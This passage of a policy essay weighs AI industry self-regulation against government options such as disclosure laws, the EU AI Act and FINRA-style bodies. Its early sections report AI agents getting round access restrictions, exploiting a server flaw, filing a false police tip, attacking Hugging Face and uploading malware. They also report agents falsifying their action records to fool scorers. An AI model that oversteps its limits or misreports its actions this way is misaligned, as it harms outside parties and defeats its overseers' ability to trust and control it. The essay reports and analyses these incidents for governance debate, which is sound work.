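On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly persistent, with much worse results.

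The best-known case involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent the police a message claiming to come from someone who had seen a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not told it to avoid forms. The company thinks Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

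Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department published a statement before Anthropic's report. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to report known incidents promptly would have shortened it by only about a week. A duty to monitor tests as they run would have helped much more.

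The tip did little harm because it went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police said their own safeguards had limited the impact. If the message had been more convincing, detectives might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also began to remove or fix training exercises that reward models for getting around restrictions. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case in the company's tests. That result is encouraging, but the tests were not very demanding because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

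The suspension also has a drawback for safety, because customers use Claude on the live internet. If Anthropic tests it only offline, the tests will pose less risk to outsiders, but the company may learn less about how the model behaves after release.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Defenders of self-regulation can point to a better example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release widely in a secure way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Although no law required it to, the company held back a wide release and gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

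Anthropic identified the danger before any customer had the model. It also examined the model with interpretability tools. TechRadar reports that the researchers found signals linked to concealment and "strategic manipulation" that did not always show in the model's answers. Anthropic could therefore partly overcome the model's opacity.

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic's caution thus had a sound basis, although the evidence was stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

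On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The company had given up about two months of wider sales and used the time to let some defenders prepare, broadly in line with the argument from the value of waiting. Because it kept the weights, it could have restricted the model again if the safeguards had failed.

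The head start was short, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test by August. Anthropic also chose who would benefit from Project Glasswing, and organisations it left out had to wait, even if their software was just as important. Nobody can say how many attacks the programme prevented.

The restriction also applied only to customers, not to Anthropic's own tests. Mythos Preview ran the commands on the university server in the October disclosure. In one test, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository that most Python programmers rely on. This concerned Anthropic more than any of the other three break-ins. A cautious release therefore does not protect outsiders from what a model does before release.

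### How the cases bear on self-regulation

| | Hugging Face break-in | False tip to the police | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the problem | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days after the attack began | 72 days | Before release |
| Who bore the cost | Mainly Hugging Face, also OpenAI | The police, slightly | Anthropic, and users who had to wait |
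| Could it be undone? | Mostly, except for copied data | Yes | Yes |
| Features that mattered most | Spillover and concentration | Spillover | Irreversibility, as a reason for caution |

Companies deserve some credit for what they found and published. The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and might never have found out that an AI model had written it. Anthropic began searching for its own failures after a rival's disclosure, which suggests that companies can put useful pressure on one another even without a formal code. Both companies also accepted research delays to improve their safeguards, and both signed the White House Accord.

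But these corrections came after the event, and the people harmed by the mistakes had no say in whether to run the tests. Hugging Face could not have refused to be part of ExploitGym, because it did not know that OpenAI's agents might attack it. Customers could not have protected it by refusing to buy the main model in the attack, because that model was never for sale. This is the clearest support the cases give to any of the four arguments.

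Both companies ran these tests largely to find out how dangerous or reliable their models were, so fewer tests would not necessarily make the public safer. Government testing can be dangerous too. Anthropic mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anyone who tests such models needs strong barriers and someone with the authority to stop a test.

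Opacity may matter more in future. METR found that about 7% of the agents it examined had falsified parts of their records, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the examples it saw were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. Companies and outside investigators both rely on these records, so a company could publish a false account of an incident without knowing it.

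### What the cases cannot show

The known incidents are a biased sample, because they include only those that a victim noticed or that a company found and decided to publish. OpenAI reported more than 80 to California's attorney general, and The Decoder writes that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Companies search their records with different methods and degrees of effort, so a company with many published incidents may just have looked harder than its rivals.

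The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If one in every hundred incidents like those OpenAI reported became a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none among 80 would still be about 45% (0.99^80). With 95% confidence, 80 incidents without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 4%. Even that limit assumes that the incidents are alike and independent, and that future models will be no more dangerous than those of 2026.

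Small failures can still reveal the causes of larger ones, as they do in nuclear power and aviation. The attack on Hugging Face exposed weak barriers, unmonitored tests and warnings that did not reach the right people, all of which OpenAI can fix. A larger disaster might have other causes. The agents in July were easy to notice because they overloaded a service, set off alerts and described their plans in plain language. A more capable model trying to avoid detection might do none of these things. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

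The cases also did little to test the argument about irreversibility, because the companies kept control of the weights throughout. OpenAI could shut down its agents once it understood what they were doing. But it expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, and no developer could shut down agents running on a downloaded copy of the model.

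## Would government regulation do better on the same four features?

A government could not shut down those agents either. Several of these problems come from the technology, so public officials would face them as much as company executives do. A flaw in self-regulation is therefore a reason to prefer government regulation only if governments, with the staff, budgets and politics they actually have, would handle the same problem better.

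### Why defenders of self-regulation distrust a regulator

Many defenders of self-regulation begin by arguing that government lacks the expertise to regulate AI. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* accepts that AI needs regulation, but argues that nobody in government can or should work out how to do it, so the companies causing the disruption have to. Experts are also expensive to hire. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

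Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that legislators often underfund even the agencies they support. Both American parties wanted controls on chip exports, but the bureau that enforces them had too little funding and outdated computer systems. Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes have nevertheless recruited able staff. The institutes' tests of Chinese models support this, so the shortage of expertise seems to be a serious problem for regulators but not an insurmountable one.

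Regulations also go out of date. Ball points out that many legal thresholds based on training compute would have missed the first models trained to reason at length, although these were clearly at the frontier. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy within weeks, while a legislature may take years. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the older example of an American environmental law that requires reviews sometimes lasting more than four or five years, which have delayed clean-energy projects.

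Regulation can also slow useful work. Ball worries that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose income AI threatens. They could press for rules that make AI less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its work. These groups might capture the regulator, whereas critics of the AI industry usually fear that AI companies will.

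Finally, a regulator would have power over a technology that much of the economy depends on. Thomas describes how, in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A new agency might not be much better protected from politics, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

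This episode is a good reason to fear arbitrary power, but it is a weak argument against a licensing law, because the government acted without one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials who publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI" admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. If governments will intervene anyway when frightened enough, a statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could protect companies as well as the public.

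### Voluntary pledges as a first stage of law

Wildeford takes a more favourable view of self-regulation, as preparation for law. One company writes a policy, then several companies and a government agree on broad goals. The practices that work become normal in the industry, and legislators eventually impose them on companies that have not adopted them. Airlines developed many safety practices through their associations before these became federal rules. Legislators who wait can copy methods that already work, which lowers the risk of a bad law.

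Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time for this, whereas aviation had decades. Other industries also learned from disasters that were terrible but limited, such as the 1911 collapse of a Pennsylvania dam, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe might leave no comparable chance to learn. Wildeford therefore supports voluntary pledges as a start and expects governments to need stronger measures earlier than usual.

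The White House Accord fits the first half of this sequence, since its signatories wrote that its four steps might eventually become law, but it doesn't oblige anyone to complete the second half. A pledge can also delay the law it was supposed to prepare for, because companies govern themselves voluntarily "in part to stave off" government intervention, according to the law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal.

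### The argument from other countries

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine. But Koonin disputes that governments can restrain the development of ever more capable models, and identifies three obstacles.

Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with a restriction on AI. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants and rare materials, whereas AI developers use published methods and chips that anyone can buy. Countries also break agreements that become costly, as many have done with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and breaking a restriction on AI could bring them military as well as economic advantages. Because AI has benefits such as better diagnosis and faster drug discovery, far more people would oppose a long restriction on it than ever opposed limits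 on nuclear weapons.

Banking supervision, which Anthropic took as the model for its arrangement with METR, works partly because banks cannot easily escape it, since they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin argues that an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its weights. A rule that slowed only Western companies would then give the lead to countries with less accountability.

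Koonin overstates the first obstacle. Epoch AI's researchers can already find the largest sites, although a modest training run on rented computers may well look like weather forecasting from outside. Koonin's argument is stronger for models some months behind the frontier, which need less compute. The threat to move abroad is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that left the United States would still want American customers and might lose access to American chips.

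Even so, Koonin favors government oversight over leaving companies to regulate themselves. Koonin proposes that frontier developers be legally required to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body. Koonin also supports continuous supervision, with the power to require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. Koonin therefore disagrees with advocates of stricter regulation mostly about approval before release and global control.

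The Trump administration has been more sceptical of regulation than Koonin. In December 2025 it issued an order that sought to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 it urged Congress to adopt a single national standard. According to Koonin, the president rejected a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order on voluntary testing because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

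### What critics reply

Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants AI companies' decisions to serve the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). Wheeler later complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

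Engineers may know best how to reduce a risk, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear, so the argument from expertise is weaker here. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* calls this a question of values, which private companies answer for everyone when government leaves regulation to them. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide alone how much risk society should accept. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, agrees that elected legislatures should weigh the interests involved.

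In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, answers the charge of government incompetence by noting that the United States successfully regulated railways, nuclear energy and medicines when they were new and risky. Khan adds that laws on negligence, defective products and deception already apply to AI companies. But Khan also accuses the current administration of corruption and says it has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests. If so, giving it more authority over AI would do little good until that changed.

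Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) observes that regulation nearly always arrives well after a technology's harms have become obvious. Doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969. A late coal dust law could still protect future miners, but a late AI law would do nothing about the weights of a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. On irreversibility, then, a government that acts at its usual pace may do no better than the companies.

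### Disclosure laws

California and New York have passed laws that make companies disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Amendments postponed the New York law's duties to 1 January 2027, although Koonin writes that both laws took effect in 2026.

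These laws mainly address secrecy. A company that misleads the public about its safety practices or ignores its own framework risks a fine. Employees can report problems more safely, which matters because a few firms have so much of the industry's expertise. The laws don't make a model's internal workings easier to understand or require an official to approve a release.

Disclosure laws also resemble self-regulation, because the company still writes the framework and sets its own thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's stock market value. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, since most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

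The federal government may still override these laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress had not passed a national standard by early December 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

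A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Unlike a company that declines to make a pledge with no law behind it, Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Companies still have a lot of influence over the details. Thomas notes that the Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of people from industry. Europe therefore still relies on company expertise, a dependence that defenders of self-regulation emphasise.

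The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This would work for a closed model, because the developer could switch off access for European customers, but not for an open-weight model once its weights had been released. The Act also gives most open-weight models lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk, so it depends heavily on officials recognising a dangerous model early.

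### Approval before release

Licensing each release would deal with irreversibility more directly, because an official could refuse permission while the developer still had the only copy of the model. Amodei asked for something close to this on 30 November 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he wants the government to be able to block training or releases. He also suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based at the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

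An approval system would depend on the same imperfect tests that companies use now. Suppose officials review 200 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and their tests catch 60% of the dangerous models but wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. They would block 12 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. Of the 179 models they approved, 8 would be dangerous, so the chance that a released model is dangerous would fall from 10% to about 4.5%.

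A company could run the same tests, but under an approval system somebody who does not profit from the release decides what to do about a bad result, and the company cannot drop the tests when a rival catches up. The 9 safe models count against approval, as defenders of self-regulation are right to point out. Koonin doubts that formal tests would work even this well, because general-purpose models pose many different risks, people use them in many ways, and the technology changes quickly.

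Requiring approval before release would also not cover what a company does with a model internally. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model would not have needed a release licence. Amodei's proposal is broader because the government could also block training, but an agency would then have to judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

The United States has no such law, but China comes closer. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment concentrates on prohibited content, and it has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of many of the world's most capable open models. An approval system therefore prevents irreversible releases only if officials consider them dangerous.

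Leading companies' requests for strict rules also deserve some suspicion. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that start-ups could not afford it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who believes many of the companies' fears are genuine but notes that cheap open-weight models threaten their business. These motives are a reason to check whose products a rule would exclude, but they don't show the rule is wrong.

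### A supervised industry body

Several people have proposed a compromise based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. Every American brokerage has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for customers. FINRA writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. Members' fees gave FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it.

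The SEC can block or change FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need SEC approval after public comment, a process that often takes a few months. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Thomas argued in April 2026 that Congress should create an equivalent for AI, with the Frontier Model Forum as the industry body and a new federal agency above it. Compulsory membership would address the race between companies, since no member could gain customers by skipping a required test. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. A developer that released the model without completing them could be fined or have the model suspended.

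In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body led by the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, it would use test scores to decide which models count as frontier and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security threats. Thomas reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another version, in which the regulator would report to the SEC.

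Who runs the body would matter as much as its powers. Thomas's more detailed design, published after these proposals, would give a majority of board seats to members with no ties to the industry, as at FINRA, whose board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. If the body failed to write a rule that the federal agency had requested, the agency could write its own. A levy on compute providers would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw the money.

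FINRA has a mixed reputation. Thomas mentions that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, hid among thousands of brokerages. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would be easier to watch but would also have more influence. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis that found at least 13 brokerages that, judging by their public records, deserved a FINRA warning label. It also quotes an analyst who thinks that most technology vendors cannot regulate themselves and that conflicts of interest are inevitable.

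The Cato Institute raised a different objection in August 2026, arguing that such a body would not stay private for long. In the 1930s an SEC chairman compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. After gaps appeared in the industry's policing of itself, Congress gave the SEC far more control over it in 1975. Constitutional limits also lead to closer government supervision, because Congress cannot simply hand coercive power to a private group. When a firm called Alpine Securities sued FINRA, an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But closer supervision makes the body slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for creating it.

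Cato would therefore split the work among several private bodies. One might test models for hacking ability under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another might test for biological risk under the health department. Public officials would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a model. Specialists might do these tests better than a single general body, but a general-purpose model could need clearance from all of them, and companies might look for the most lenient. Cato's plan also leaves the decisive power with government, so Cato and Thomas disagree about how to organise supervised self-regulation, not about whether companies should supervise themselves.

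None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by early 2027. It could produce useful standards and build a staff of experts. But without a law behind it, it could not make Meta or DeepSeek join, and its founders could leave whenever its rules became too expensive.

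Even a full version would struggle with open-weight models. Thomas suggests a public register of models that have passed the government's tests, and penalties for businesses that use unregistered models or weaken the models' safeguards. This would influence hospitals and banks, which want to obey the law, but not the criminals who might attack them.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments create a market for regulation. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. They would compete on cost and convenience, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

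Officials could then supervise perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. These regulators could pay market salaries and invest in new monitoring tools, and a single regulator could hold licences in many countries. Clark and Hadfield insist that this is not self-regulation, because government sets the goals and companies cannot opt out.

The scheme suits self-driving cars better than frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield warn that if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI, there may not be enough business for several competing regulators. A regulator with only one or two clients could hardly risk offending them.

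The results of regulation would also be hard to measure. A government could not judge a regulator by counting catastrophes the way it counts car accidents. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1% a year for each company, it would need about 300 years without one at a single company, or 30 years without one across ten similar companies. It would have to rely on tests instead, so opaque models would be a problem for government regulation too.

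Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that met the standards could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose providers are not normally liable for their customers' crimes.

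This would give outsiders a better view of the companies that joined, but those companies would worry less about harming third parties, since victims would lose a possible route to compensation. Companies that do not fear lawsuits would also have the least reason to join. SB 813, a California bill with a similar structure, was still pending in April 2026. Thomas makes the related criticism that, because participation would be voluntary, the bill could not stop competition from driving companies to neglect safety.

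### International agreement

Only an agreement among governments could bind developers in every major country. Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. Each country believes it must overtake the other, and mutual distrust has overshadowed their talks. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

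The United Nations is even further from binding rules. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, but neither can impose obligations on a company or country. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the British government wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI.

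Trager proposes an international standards body as a more realistic first step. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) explains how such standards can bind without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which leading economies founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. International standards on how much capital banks must hold work because national regulators enforce them. Similar enforcement could work on AI companies that need foreign customers, but it would put less pressure on somebody who gives model weights away.

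Narrow agreements may be easier to reach. Koonin suggests rules on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons, or to kill without meaningful human control. These uses have few benefits, so governments would give up little by banning them. An agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA would be easier to verify, because inspectors can check the laboratories that make it. Screening would also protect people from a model that nobody could withdraw after its release.

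### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | A released model cannot be recalled | Harm crosses borders | A few firms hold the power | Models are opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | No power to stop a release | Cover companies that do business in the state | Small fines | Less secrecy, but models no easier to understand |
| EU AI Act | Requires developers to test and reduce risks | Covers foreign companies that want European customers | Large fines | Officials can demand documents and test models |
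| Approval before release | Officials can stop a release in time | Covers only companies within the country's reach | Companies no longer have the last word | Depends on imperfect tests |
| Supervised industry body | Can require tests before release | Covers members and some business use of foreign models | Compulsory membership, but companies help write the rules | Expert staff with access |
| Licensed private regulators | Depends on the goals government sets | Could operate in many countries | Perhaps too few clients for real competition | Results hard to measure |
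| Ball's opt-in scheme | Companies can stay out | Fewer lawsuits from victims | Companies choose whether to join | Yearly audits of participants |
| International agreement | Could stop releases in every member country | The most direct answer | Depends on national enforcement | Compliance hard to verify |

Unlike companies' promises, national law carries penalties, and a company cannot cancel a legal obligation when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic cancelled its promise to pause. The law can also require access on terms that the company does not set. For example, a legislature could let inspectors study records of real use that METR cannot see, with safeguards for customers' privacy.

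Neither addition recalls published weights, makes a model's internals readable, or binds a company in a country without such a law. National law can still do better than a voluntary code by covering more companies. In the earlier example of ten developers, a code that only five joined left a 26% yearly chance of at least one dangerous release. If a law covers eight of the ten and cuts each covered developer's risk from 5% to 1%, as the code did for its members, the overall risk falls to 17%. If the law cuts each covered developer's risk only to 2%, the overall risk is 23%, still lower than under the code. If it cuts that risk only to 3%, the overall risk is 29%, higher than under the code.

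With these numbers, the law does better if it at least halves the risk from each developer it covers. A regulator could therefore be much less skilled than the companies and still protect the public better, but not if its rules were mostly paperwork or drove several of the eight developers abroad.
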